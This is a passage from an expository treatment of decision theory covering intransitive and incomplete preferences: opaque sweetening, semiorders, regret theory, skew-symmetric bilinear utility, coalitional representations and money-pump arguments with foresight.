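The continuity condition differs from the one in the earlier list of axioms, which requires that whenever L ≽ M ≽ N, the agent is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N. If the agent's preferences have gaps, there may be no such mixture, because as L becomes more likely, the mixture may go from worse than M, to not comparable with M, to better than M.

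The set of functions is unique only in the sense that any two sets representing the same preferences generate the same functions when we rescale functions by positive numbers, add constants, and take weighted averages and limits. Dubra and his co-authors left open whether a similar theorem holds when each lottery has finitely many possible prizes but the set of prizes to draw from can be any size. Leonetti shows that, with a suitable continuity condition, the theorem holds if the set of prizes is countable and fails for every uncountable set.

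Suppose the cautious program compares lotteries by expected rent and expected commute. A coin toss between A and B has an expected rent of 800 and an expected commute of 32.5 minutes, so the program prefers the toss to D. D is therefore no longer maximal once lotteries are available, which explains why no weighted sum selects it.

It is strange for the program to prefer the toss to D, though, because it is certain to get either A (heads) or B (tails), and it prefers neither to D.

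### Opaque sweetening

In *Take the sugar* (2010), Caspar Hare turned this kind of conflict into a well-known puzzle about someone who has no preference between two items, even after either one is slightly improved. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents the puzzle with a ski holiday and a beach holiday. A fair coin has determined which voucher is in the larger of two closed boxes and which is in the regular one. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box.

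| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | ski + $20 | beach + $20 |
| Regular box | beach | ski |

You have no preference between the holidays, and $20 doesn't change that. Do you have to take the larger box?

Hare describes two ways to answer. The first is *prospectism*, where we consider every utility function that fills the gaps in your preferences without changing the preferences you have. If all of these functions give one option a higher expected utility, you should prefer it. Each function u gives the larger box an expected utility of ½u(ski + $20) + ½u(beach + $20), and the regular box ½u(ski) + ½u(beach). The first sum is always bigger, so you should take the larger box.

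According to the second answer, *deferentialism*, you should defer to the preferences you would have if you knew what was in the boxes. You would have no preference between ski + $20 and beach if the coin landed heads, or between beach + $20 and ski if it landed tails. You already know this, so you may take either box.

Formally, deferentialism lets us use a different utility function for each result of the coin. For heads, we can use one that assigns 5 to beach and 1 to ski + $20. For tails, we can use one that assigns 5 to ski and 1 to beach + $20. The expected utility is then 5 for the regular box and 1 for the larger one.

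Hare argues for choosing the larger box because you have a reason to choose it, the $20, and no reason to choose the other. Anything you could say for the regular box, such as that it might contain the ski holiday, applies equally to the larger one. According to a review of his book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hare calls the choice between the two theories "a difficult, open problem" but favours prospectism.

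Ralf Bader reaches the same conclusion about the boxes in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). He compares the boxes' chances of giving something at least as good as each possible prize. Both boxes have a 50% chance of giving something at least as good as the ski holiday, and the same chance of giving something at least as good as the beach holiday. But only the larger box has any chance of giving something at least as good as the ski holiday plus $20.

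The disagreement is partly about whether it matters which prize goes with which result of the coin. Without the $20, both boxes offer a 50% chance of each holiday. Under the theorem of Dubra and his co-authors, an option is only a list of prizes and probabilities, so the two boxes are the same lottery, and adding $20 to one of them makes it better. A deferentialist will object that this ignores your knowledge that the boxes contain different holidays and that you have no preference between them.

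### The argument from transitivity

Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues against theories that accept the *Never Worse Principle*, which holds that if an option never does worse than the alternative, you shouldn't prefer the alternative. You never prefer the contents of the larger box, so the regular box never does worse, and the principle conflicts with a requirement to prefer the larger box. Doody claims that any plausible theory for agents with gaps that accepts this principle must violate transitivity.

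The argument doesn't assume that boxes with the same prizes and probabilities are equally good. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* gives a version with two buttons, one for each holiday, and a fair coin that has already landed. With the ski button, you get the ski holiday on heads if you push it and on tails if you don't. With the beach button, you get the beach holiday on tails if you push it and on heads if you don't.

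| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push neither | beach | ski |
| Push only the ski button | ski and beach | nothing |
| Push both | ski | beach |

Compared with pushing neither button, pushing only the ski button gains you a ski holiday on heads and loses you one on tails. The chances and the stakes are equal, so you should be indifferent between the two options. This assumes that a ski holiday is worth the same to you whether or not you also get a beach holiday, but you don't need to compare the two kinds of holiday.

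Pushing both buttons instead of only the ski button loses you a beach holiday on heads and gains you one on tails, so you should be indifferent again. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing both. Pushing neither has the same results as the regular box, and pushing both has the same results as the larger box without the money. Adding $20 to pushing both makes it better whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity you should prefer it to pushing neither, and therefore prefer the larger box to the regular one.

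So transitivity conflicts with the permission to leave the $20, not with taking it. A deferentialist could reject one of the two indifferences, but this is hard to justify. In each comparison, you have a clear preference between the two results on heads and another between the two results on tails, so neither comparison involves the missing preference between skiing and the beach.

Prospectism also has a drawback. Suppose you can either pay $2.50 for the larger box with its $20 or let a fair die decide. On a 1 you get the regular box, and on anything else you get the larger box for free. Prospectism requires you to pay. Under every utility function that values each dollar equally, both options offer the same average value from the holidays, but paying leaves you with $17.50 for certain, while the die gives you an average of about $16.67.

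Yet you know that letting the die decide can't leave you with something you like less. Five times out of six it leaves you $2.50 better off, and otherwise you get a holiday you don't rank below the one you would have paid for. Doody finds it hard to see how rationality could require you to pay, but he proves that prospectism shares this requirement with any theory that permits gaps, satisfies transitivity and dominance, and accepts the kind of indifference in the button argument. He thinks the most promising responses are to accept the requirement or to give up transitivity.

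## What remains when only transitivity fails

If we record every "neither" as a tie, an agent that answers every question has complete preferences. They may still be intransitive, and how well numbers can describe them depends on how transitivity fails. In the mildest case, indifference is intransitive but strict preference is still transitive. Nishimura and Ok call a relation quasitransitive if its strict preference is transitive. Every quasitransitive relation is acyclic, but some acyclic relations aren't quasitransitive. Transitivity fails most severely when strict preferences form a cycle.

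### Differences too small to notice

Let A, B and C be cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has the weak cycle A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A, so no one-way utility exists.

Numbers can still represent this drinker's preferences if we require a minimum difference between them. Let u be the number of lumps, and let X ≻ Y exactly when u(X) exceeds u(Y) by more than 1.

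| Pair | Difference in u | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | 2 − 1 = 1 | tie |
| C and B | 3 − 2 = 1 | tie |
| C and A | 3 − 1 = 2 | C ≻ A |

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed this kind of model because the usual theory assumes that people can detect any difference in utility. In his best-known example, someone who prefers one lump of sugar to five faces 401 cups of coffee, which range from one lump to five in steps of a hundredth of a lump. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, this person would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which contradicts their preference for one lump over five.

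Luce called such relations *semiorders*. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, give two conditions that define them. In terms of strict preference, they are:

- If X ≻ Y and Z ≻ W, then X ≻ W or Z ≻ Y.
- If X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then for any option W, X ≻ W or W ≻ Z.

Any preferences that follow a threshold t satisfy both conditions. For the first, suppose u(X) is at least u(Z). Then u(X), like u(Z), exceeds u(W) by more than t, so X ≻ W. If u(Z) is higher than u(X), the same reasoning gives Z ≻ Y. For the second, u(X) exceeds u(Z) by more than 2t, so W can't be within t of both. The earlier test with a second sweetening used this fact. Conversely, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that every semiorder on a finite set has a function u and a single threshold that represent it.

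Relations that satisfy the first condition, whether or not they satisfy the second, are called *interval orders*. Suppose three flats have quality scores of 5, 3 and 1, while a fourth has a listing so vague that its score could be anything from 1 to 5. A program picks one flat over another only if the first flat's lowest possible score is above the second's highest. It ranks the three flats with known scores in order and treats the fourth as tied with each of them. No single threshold can reproduce this, because the best and worst flats would have to be more than two thresholds apart, and the fourth could not then be within one threshold of both.

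On an infinite set, a threshold representation requires a further condition. Bosi and colleagues note that none can exist if some option is preferred to every member of an endlessly improving sequence. An ordinary utility function could give the options in the sequence the values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and give the better option 1. With a threshold t, each strict improvement adds more than t, so the utilities in the sequence eventually exceed any number assigned to the better option.

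The numbers in a threshold model are less arbitrary than ordinary utilities. Cubing the drinker's 1, 2 and 3 to get 1, 8 and 27 preserves the order but, with the same threshold, turns both ties into preferences. The numbers still aren't unique, since 0, 0.6 and 1.2 also work.

We can also recover the drinker's ranking of the cups without assigning numbers. Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, ranks X at least as high as Y when X does at least as well as Y against every option. Precisely, anything weakly preferred to X must also be weakly preferred to Y, and X must be weakly preferred to anything that Y is weakly preferred to. The drinker prefers three lumps to one but is indifferent between two and one, so this rule ranks three above two. It ranks two above one because the drinker prefers three to one but is indifferent between three and two.

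Nishimura proposes the rule as a way to judge what is good for someone whose preferences are intransitive. For the circle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, it does not rank the three options against each other. If a fourth option beats all three, the rule ranks it above them but still does not rank the three against each other. This is cautious, but each option in the circle beats one of the others and loses to the other, so these preferences alone give no reason to favour any of them.

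### Acyclic preferences

Suppose a program picks the cheaper of two flats but reports a tie if their rents differ by more than 150, since a gap that large may indicate an error in one of the listings. Given flats at 700, 800 and 900, it prefers 700 to 800 and 800 to 900, but ties 700 with 900. Strict preference is therefore not transitive, so no threshold model fits. There is still no strict cycle, because every strict preference is for a cheaper flat.

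Whenever this program prefers one flat to another, the function "minus the rent" still gives the preferred flat the higher number. Unlike a one-way utility, this function can give tied options different numbers.

On a finite set, a function of this weaker kind exists exactly when the preferences are acyclic. If they are, we can construct one with the earlier procedure for finding strict cycles, which removes unbeaten options one at a time. We assign the highest number to the first option removed, the next highest to the second, and so on. If X ≻ Y, we can't remove Y while X is still there, so we remove X first and give it a higher number. A strict cycle rules out such a function, just as it rules out a one-way utility.

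Such a function also gives a shorter proof that acyclicity guarantees a maximal option on every finite menu, because any option that beat the one with the highest number would need a higher number. Acyclicity is also necessary, since the members of a strict cycle form a menu with no maximal option. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give this as the reason economists have studied acyclic preferences so closely. Acyclicity isn't sufficient on infinite menus. For example, if more money is always better and the amount is unlimited, no amount is maximal.

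Choosing maximal options satisfies two consistency properties. One is the contraction property, which the polite cake eater violated. The other is that any option permitted on each of two menus is also permitted on the combined menu. Sen proved in 1971 that these two properties together characterise the choice of maximal options. Both allow an added option to rule out one of two tied options but not the other. From the flats at 700 and 900, the program may take either, but once the flat at 800 is available, only the one at 700 is maximal.

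### One table and four rules

Ordinary ways of comparing options can produce strict cycles. In this table, the columns have equal weight and each row contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The columns could be criteria, voters, or equally likely states of the world. A minus B gives −1, −1 and 2. B minus C and C minus A give the same three numbers in different orders. So in every pair, one option is ahead by 2 in one column and behind by 1 in the other two. Which option wins depends on how we combine these differences.

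| Rule | A against B | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| add the differences | −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 | A ~ B ~ C ~ A |
| cube the differences, then add | −1 − 1 + 8 = 6 | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A |
| count the columns each option wins | 1 for A, 2 for B | A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A |
| require a win in every column | neither wins | three gaps |

Adding the differences is the same as comparing row totals, so the row total is a utility function for this rule, and it gives all three options 6. Requiring unanimity produces a transitive but incomplete preference, and the three columns form a multi-utility representation of it. Cubing and counting both produce complete preferences, but these are cyclic, and the two cycles run in opposite directions.

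Addition, cubing and counting all apply a function f to each difference and add the results. For addition f(d) = d, for cubing f(d) = d³, and for counting f(d) is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether d is positive, zero or negative. We can also raise the size of each difference to some other power k and keep its sign. Comparing A with B then gives 2ᵏ − 2, which is positive if k is above 1 and negative if it is below 1. For these three options, ordinary addition (k = 1) is therefore the boundary between the two cycles.

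This has a more general explanation. Suppose f treats gains and losses symmetrically, so f(−d) = −f(d), but f(a + b) ≠ f(a) + f(b) for some positive a and b. Then we can choose three options so that the first minus the second, the second minus the third, and the third minus the first each give differences of −a, −b and a + b, with a + b in a different column each time. All three comparisons give f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b), which isn't zero, so the options form a cycle in one direction or the other. If the columns can contain any numbers, the only increasing functions f that rule out such cycles are therefore positive constants times d, which amounts to comparing totals.

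With two columns and the same strictly increasing, symmetric f for both, cycles can't occur. The larger difference always decides the preference, so the rule gives the same ranking as adding the two columns. Two criteria can produce a cycle if they use different functions. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) gives an example in which Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. Each dish tastes better than the one before by 0.3. Paying $2 more counts for only 0.001 against a dish, but paying $4 more counts for 0.799. Fred therefore prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, but pizza to saltimbocca.

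| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Baumann argues that Fred isn't irrational, because the cycle results from two ordinary features of human choice. Fred cares about more than one thing, and his concern about money isn't proportional to the amount. Baumann would regard a cycle as irrational in someone who cared only about taste. The weak point seems to be the money column. Going from $2 to $6 adds four dollars whether or not Fred stops at $4, but he counts the increase as 0.002 in total if it comes in two steps and 0.799 if it comes in one. Baumann can reply that Fred only compares two dishes at a time, but then the example assumes that values belong to comparisons, which a defender of transitivity denies.

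### Voters and marriage partners

If the columns are voters, counting columns is majority rule. The voters have the same preferences as in Condorcet's paradox, with the names B and C swapped.

An individual can reach the same result by counting criteria instead of votes. The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time (*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, 1954). Fishburn gives the descriptions of the partners, which we can label with the letters from the table.

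| Partner | Looks | Wealth | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plain | well off | very intelligent |
| B | good looking | rich | fairly intelligent |
| C | very good looking | poor | intelligent |

If the best partner on each criterion scores 3, the next 2 and the last 1, the scores are the numbers in the table above. A is better than C on wealth and intelligence, C is better than B on looks and intelligence, and B is better than A on looks and wealth. Seventeen of the students chose cyclically, preferring A to C, C to B and B to A.

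May concluded that utility theory can't reflect people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, because it requires transitivity. The experiment supports a narrower claim better. It shows that some people's choices form the cycle we would expect if they counted criteria, but it used descriptions designed to produce one. (Later experiments have looked at how common cycles are.)

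### Numbers for pairs

We can't represent a strict cycle by assigning a number to each of A, B and C, but we can by assigning a number to each *pair* of options. A *comparison function* φ satisfies φ(X, Y) = −φ(Y, X), with X ≻ Y exactly when φ(X, Y) is positive and a tie when it is zero. For the cubing rule, φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 6.

An ordinary utility function u gives the comparison function φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y). A comparison function has this form exactly when, for all X, Y and Z,

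φ(X, Y) + φ(Y, Z) = φ(X, Z).

If φ is a difference of utilities, the equation holds because u(Y) cancels. Conversely, if the equation always holds, we can choose any option O as a reference point and define u(X) = φ(X, O). The equation then gives φ(X, Y) + φ(Y, O) = φ(X, O), so φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y). The equation fails for the cubing rule, because φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) = 12 but φ(A, C) = −6.

A comparison function φ can fail this test even if the preferences are transitive. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C and A ≻ C, and φ is 1 for all three preferences. Then φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) = 2 but φ(A, C) = 1, although the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences. The equation tests whether φ itself is a difference of utilities. The preferences have a utility function if the equation holds for at least one comparison function that represents them.

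Every complete relation has a comparison function, since we can use 1 for a preference, 0 for a tie and −1 for the reverse preference. The economist Wayne Shafer showed in 1974 that continuous preferences over bundles of goods have a continuous comparison function, a stronger result cited in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020).

Comparison functions are general enough to impose few restrictions, but they do impose some. Aguiar and colleagues describe a shopper who spends 22 on each of three trips, at different prices. The second trip's basket would have cost only 13 on the first trip, as would the third trip's basket on the second trip and the first trip's basket on the third. If the shopper always wants more, each choice reveals a strict preference for the basket bought over the cheaper one, and these preferences form a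 cycle. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits these purchases.

A comparison function that increases in the same way does fit them. Aguiar and colleagues prove that such a function fits a finite record of purchases exactly when the record contains no direct reversal. In a direct reversal, the shopper buys one basket when they could afford a second, and on another occasion buys the second when the first is strictly cheaper. Comparison functions therefore allow long cycles but must still rank each pair of baskets consistently.

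As with the function of menu and choice discussed earlier, we cannot infer anything about some pairs from the answers for others unless we restrict φ further. The column rules restrict φ by calculating it from the properties of the options, while theories of choice under uncertainty calculate it from possible payoffs.

### Regret

Suppose the columns of the table are three equally likely states of the world, and the numbers are payoffs. An agent that chooses B over A will get 1 in the third state when it could have had 3. It may expect to regret this more than it would regret choosing A and getting 1 less in each of the other two states.

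Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built regret theory on this idea in 1982. In the theory's general form, an agent prefers act F to act G when the sum of P(s) × φ(F(s), G(s)) over all states s is positive, where P(s) is the probability of state s and φ compares the two acts' results in that state. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the agent prefers the act with higher expected utility. Cubing the differences instead makes missing out by 2 count eight times as much as missing out by 1. The agent then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A to avoid the larger regret each time.

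All three acts give a one-third chance of each payoff, so someone who cared only about payoffs and their probabilities would have to be indifferent between the acts. The cycle depends on which payoffs occur together in the same state, as the puzzle of the two holiday vouchers did.

Fishburn gives a larger example with four equally likely states.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
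| F | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| G | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| H | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| K | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

F pays $1,000 more than G in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. The same is true of G compared with H, H with K, and K with F. Someone who wants to do better in most states therefore has the cyclic preferences F ≻ G ≻ H ≻ K ≻ F. Someone who cubes the differences has the reverse cycle, because one difference of $3,000 then outweighs three differences of $1,000.

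Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, also derives a version of regret theory for choices between two acts from axioms similar to Savage's axioms for expected utility, but without transitivity. These pairwise preferences don't determine what to choose from three or more acts, a problem that Loomes and Sugden (1987) take up in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. Sugden's axioms for larger menus let the preference between two acts depend on what else is available. This is psychologically plausible, since we can regret missing any act we turned down, but it means that no single preference relation guides choice from every menu.

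### A best lottery in a cycle

A cyclic agent has no maximal option among A, B and C, but it may have one if it can also choose lotteries over them. Fishburn's theory of *skew-symmetric bilinear* (SSB) utility explains this. He developed it in 1982 from a formula that Germain Kreweras described in 1961. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(X, Y) = −φ(Y, X). "Bilinear" means that we extend φ to lotteries by averaging. If lottery p gives X with probability p(X) and lottery q gives Y with probability q(Y), then φ(p, q) is the sum of p(X) × q(Y) × φ(X, Y) over all X and Y.

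Brandl and Brandt show that preferences over lotteries have such a representation exactly when they satisfy three conditions:

- Continuity: small changes to the lotteries don't reverse a strict preference.
- Convexity: if two lotteries are both better than p, or both worse, so is any mixture of them. The same holds for weak preference.
- Symmetry: a technical condition on mixtures, which Fishburn explained as the idea that p is preferred to q exactly as strongly as q is dispreferred to p.

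If we add transitivity and independence, φ(p, q) becomes the difference between two expected utilities. Without them, the theory permits cycles and violations of independence. Let A, B and C now be prizes with φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 6. The agent prefers A to B, but if we replace each prize with a coin toss between that prize and C, φ becomes ¼ × (6 − 6 − 6 + 0) = −1.5, so the agent prefers the toss that includes B.

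Preferring whichever die is more likely to win is another special case, in which φ(x, y) is 1 if x is the higher number and −1 if y is. For each pair in the earlier example, φ is 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9. The agent ranks the numbers on the dice in the usual order but has cyclic preferences over the dice themselves. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

The lottery that gives the prizes A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each ties with A, because its value against A is ⅓ × (0 − 6 + 6) = 0. By symmetry, it also ties with B and C. Since φ is an average, it ties with every lottery over the three prizes, so none of these lotteries is strictly preferred to it. For the same reason, nobody can gain an advantage over an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

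John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that, for any finite set of options, some lottery over them is at least as preferred as every other. In a game where one player chooses p, the other chooses q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q), swapping p and q reverses the payment, so neither player has an advantage. By the theorem, each player then has a strategy that never loses on average. The first player's strategy is a lottery p with φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, so p is at least as preferred as every other lottery.

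Hugo Sonnenschein proved a more general result in 1971, which *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) restates. The result, which doesn't require a formula for φ, is that a closed and convex set of lotteries over finitely many options has a maximal element if two conditions hold. First, any mixture of lotteries better than p is itself better than p. Second, if p is better than q, then p is also better than every lottery close enough to q.

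The probabilities are not always equal. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates who must choose among four proposals, A, B, C and D, for dividing a national budget. They let φ be the difference in votes between each pair of proposals. A beats B by 40, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D beats B by 10 but loses to A and C by 80 each.

For a mixture of A, B and C to tie with A, its share of B times 40 must equal its share of C times 10. To tie with B, its share of A times 40 must also equal its share of C times 10. The shares are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. C gets the largest share, even though it beats A only narrowly and loses to B, because each proposal's share depends on the margin between the other two, and A beats B by a large margin. This mixture beats D, and removing D doesn't change it. In general, choosing best lotteries in this way satisfies the contraction property, even if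 the underlying preferences are cyclic.

If no other option beats X, the agent can choose X without mixing. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that, under majority rule, getting one option for certain is a best lottery exactly when no other option beats it. This is because φ(X, Y) for a lottery Y is an average of its values for single options, so it can't be negative if none of those values is.

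A budget can be a mixture, because each department can receive a weighted average of the proposed amounts. For options that can't be divided, the lottery must end with A, B or C. If the agent draws A, it still prefers C. The lottery is the agent's best choice before the draw, but an agent free to choose again afterwards would be back in the cycle.

### Relations that satisfy neither axiom

Fishburn's table of four acts also shows that transitivity and completeness can fail together. Suppose an agent weakly prefers one act to another only if the first is at least as good as the second in at least three of the four states. The cycle F ≻ G ≻ H ≻ K ≻ F remains, because each act beats the next in three states. But F beats H in two states and loses in the other two, and the same is true of G and K, so both pairs are gaps.

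A comparison function can't represent this agent, because it leaves no room for gaps. A multi-utility representation can't either, because it requires transitivity. In 2016, Nishimura and Ok published a representation that combines ideas from both. Instead of one set of utility functions, it uses several sets, which Aguiar and colleagues call coalitions. X ≽ Y exactly when, in at least one coalition, every function gives X at least as high a value as Y. As a formula, with U for a coalition and u for a function in it, X ≽ Y exactly when

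max over U of (min over u in U of (u(X) − u(Y))) ≥ 0.

The minimum is taken over the functions in each coalition and gives the one least favourable to X. The maximum is then taken over the coalitions and gives the one where that function is most favourable to X. For the four acts, each function gives an act's payoff in one state, and the coalitions are all groups of three states.

The three-column table produces three kinds of relation, depending on which columns form a coalition. If the only coalition is all three columns together, a preference requires unanimity, and every pair is a gap because no pair meets that requirement. If any two columns form a coalition, the result is the majority cycle. If each column is a coalition on its own, every pair is a tie, because each option beats the other in at least one column.

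Aguiar and colleagues model one person's moods as coalitions. A shopper compares bundles of vegetables, chocolate and meat. In a stoic mood, she uses several weightings that favour vegetables over meat, and judges one bundle at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high under all of them. In a hedonistic mood, her weightings favour chocolate over meat. In a flexible mood, she uses just two weightings, one from the stoic mood and one from the hedonistic mood. Given the bundles (21, 0, 0), (10, 10, 0) and (0, 10.8, 10.8), she ranks the first above the second in the stoic mood, the second above the third in the flexible mood, and the third above the first in the hedonistic mood. She cannot rank (14, 0, 7) against (10, 10, 0) in any mood, so her preferences have a gap as well as a cycle.

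On a finite set, coalitions can represent *any* relation in which each option is at least as preferred as itself. For every weak preference X ≽ Y, we can form the coalition of all functions that give X at least as high a value as Y. For any other ranking of two different options, Z over W, this coalition includes a function that gives Z a lower value than W, so X ≽ Y is the only preference between different options that all its functions support. Together, the coalitions therefore support exactly the preferences we started with.

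We therefore learn almost nothing about an agent from the existence of such a representation, unless the coalitions are few or we have some independent reason to choose them. Bosi and colleagues object that a set of sets of functions requires too much information, and propose functions that assign numbers to only some of the options. For the circle, we could use one function for A and B, another for B and C, and a third for C and A. This is simpler, but it amounts to ranking each pair separately.

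For lotteries, independence provides some of the missing structure. Kazuhiro Hara, Ok and Gil Riella published a coalitional version of expected utility in 2019. Leonetti proves a similar theorem for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, assuming only that each lottery is weakly preferred to itself and that preferences satisfy independence. These conditions hold exactly when there is a family of sets of utility functions such that L ≽ M if and only if every set contains a function that gives L at least as high an expected utility as M.

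Here every coalition must contain a supporter of L, whereas in the maxmin version some coalition must support L unanimously. Majority rule fits both descriptions, because at least two of three columns favour X exactly when both columns in some pair favour X, and also exactly when every pair includes at least one column that favours it.

If preferences satisfy independence but not transitivity, there may be no best lottery. Suppose the columns of the three-option table are voters' utilities, and a majority compares lotteries by expected utility. A lottery with equal chances of A, B and C gives each voter an expected utility of 2. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of C gives them 2.25, 2.5 and 1.25, so two of the three voters prefer it. For every lottery over these options, there is another that a majority prefers, because we can always raise two voters' expected utilities slightly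 by lowering the third's.

Brandl and Brandt mention the general problem, which Richard Zeckhauser pointed out in 1969. With SSB utility, the lottery that gives each option an equal chance is a best lottery for the same three voters, because φ averages the majority results for pairs of options. However, the SSB comparison violates independence. Comparing expected utilities satisfies independence but gives no best lottery.

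## Whether circular preferences can be exploited

A job candidate compares three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because one step in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because he would give up two steps in rank for $1,000.

In Gustafsson's version of the story, the candidate already has contract A when the dean hints that C might be available. He pays the dean $20 for C, then another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean is hinting at C again. This is a *money pump*, a series of offers in which an agent, by following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free.

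Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, told the story first, with a "cynical department head" and bribes of $25, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their main objection to the circular preferences was that a rational choice selects an option to which no other is preferred, and here there is no such option. Gustafsson finds it unclear whether they meant the bribes to show that the candidate pays for what he already had. Someone who accepts the Uncovered-Choice Rule can answer the main objection, since that rule permits choosing any of the three contracts, but the loss of $60 is harder to explain away.

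### Foresight

A single payment is enough for the pump to work. Let A− be A minus a fee small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B, and suppose that it also prefers C to A−. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−, and leaves as soon as the agent refuses. An agent that judges each offer on its own accepts all three and pays to get A back. The circular program has to do this, because it is reset before every question and has no information about later offers.

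A plan alone doesn't protect the agent. It might plan to accept two swaps and stop at B, which the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits. But once it has B, it can get A only by paying the fee, and it prefers A− to B.

A more careful agent would look ahead. Gustafsson thinks the argument has to allow for this, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. So suppose the agent knows all the offers in advance and uses *backward induction*. It works out what it would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide what it would do at the one before, and continues back to the first offer.

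| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− for B | A− | B | accept |
| B for C | A−, because it would accept the next offer | C | refuse |
| C for A | C, because it would refuse the next offer | A | accept |

The agent swaps A for C and stops. It has paid nothing, and it prefers what it has to what it started with.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) gets around this with a more persistent exploiter, who makes three offers in total and repeats any offer the agent refuses. With one offer left, the agent accepts, whatever it has. With two left, an agent that has A will end up with B if it accepts and C if it refuses, so it accepts. An agent that has C will end up with A− if it accepts and B if it refuses, so it accepts too. At the start, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so the agent accepts and eventually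 pays.

The weak point is the prediction about what happens after a refusal. If refusing is irrational, an agent that has just refused has some evidence of its own irrationality. It might then choose badly at later offers, or expect to, so we can no longer be sure that it would end up with B.

### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this problem by changing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A. The exploiter first offers A−, which means asking the agent to pay the fee for nothing. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B in exchange for A, and if the agent refuses again, the exploiter offers C instead. Accepting any offer ends the series, and an agent that refuses all three keeps A.

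Working backwards, the agent reasons as follows:

- At the offer of C, it would have to choose between C and A. It prefers C, so it would accept.
- At the offer of B, accepting gives B and refusing leads to C. It prefers B, so it would accept.
- At the offer of A−, accepting gives A− and refusing leads to B. It prefers A−, so it accepts.

The agent therefore pays at the first offer, although it could have kept A for free by refusing everything.

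This version doesn't require the agent to trust itself after an irrational choice, because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that an agent that has made no irrational choice chooses rationally and expects to go on doing so. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse A−. If it could then rationally refuse B too, it would still be rational when the exploiter offered C, so it would take C. It would know this when offered B, and it prefers B to C, so it can't rationally refuse B. The agent can work this out at the start, so it knows that refusing A− would leave it with B. Since it prefers A− to B, it can't rationally refuse A− after all.

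The same method works for longer cycles. The exploiter asks for the fee first, then offers the other options in the order they appear in the cycle. The fee can also be large if, for each preference in the cycle, the agent would pay one cent more for the option it prefers. Suppose the last offer is C for one cent, preceded by B for two cents, A for three, C for four, and so on back. At each offer, the agent would rather pay the extra cent than wait for the next option. About a hundred million steps back, the opening offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02, and the agent accepts it.

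(Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump*, from 2014, answers the foresight objection by applying dominance reasoning to a modified pump, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't find his approach quite satisfactory.)

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson sets out the premises in detail. The main ones, most of which he also needs for his arguments against other kinds of preferences, are:

- *Backward induction.* An agent that has made no irrational choice predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
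- *Unexploitability.* It is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.
- *A price for every strict preference.* If X ≻ Y, there is a souring X− with X ≻ X− ≻ Y.
- *Decision-Tree Separability.* Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- *Preferential Invulnerability.* If having certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

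#### Looking ahead differently

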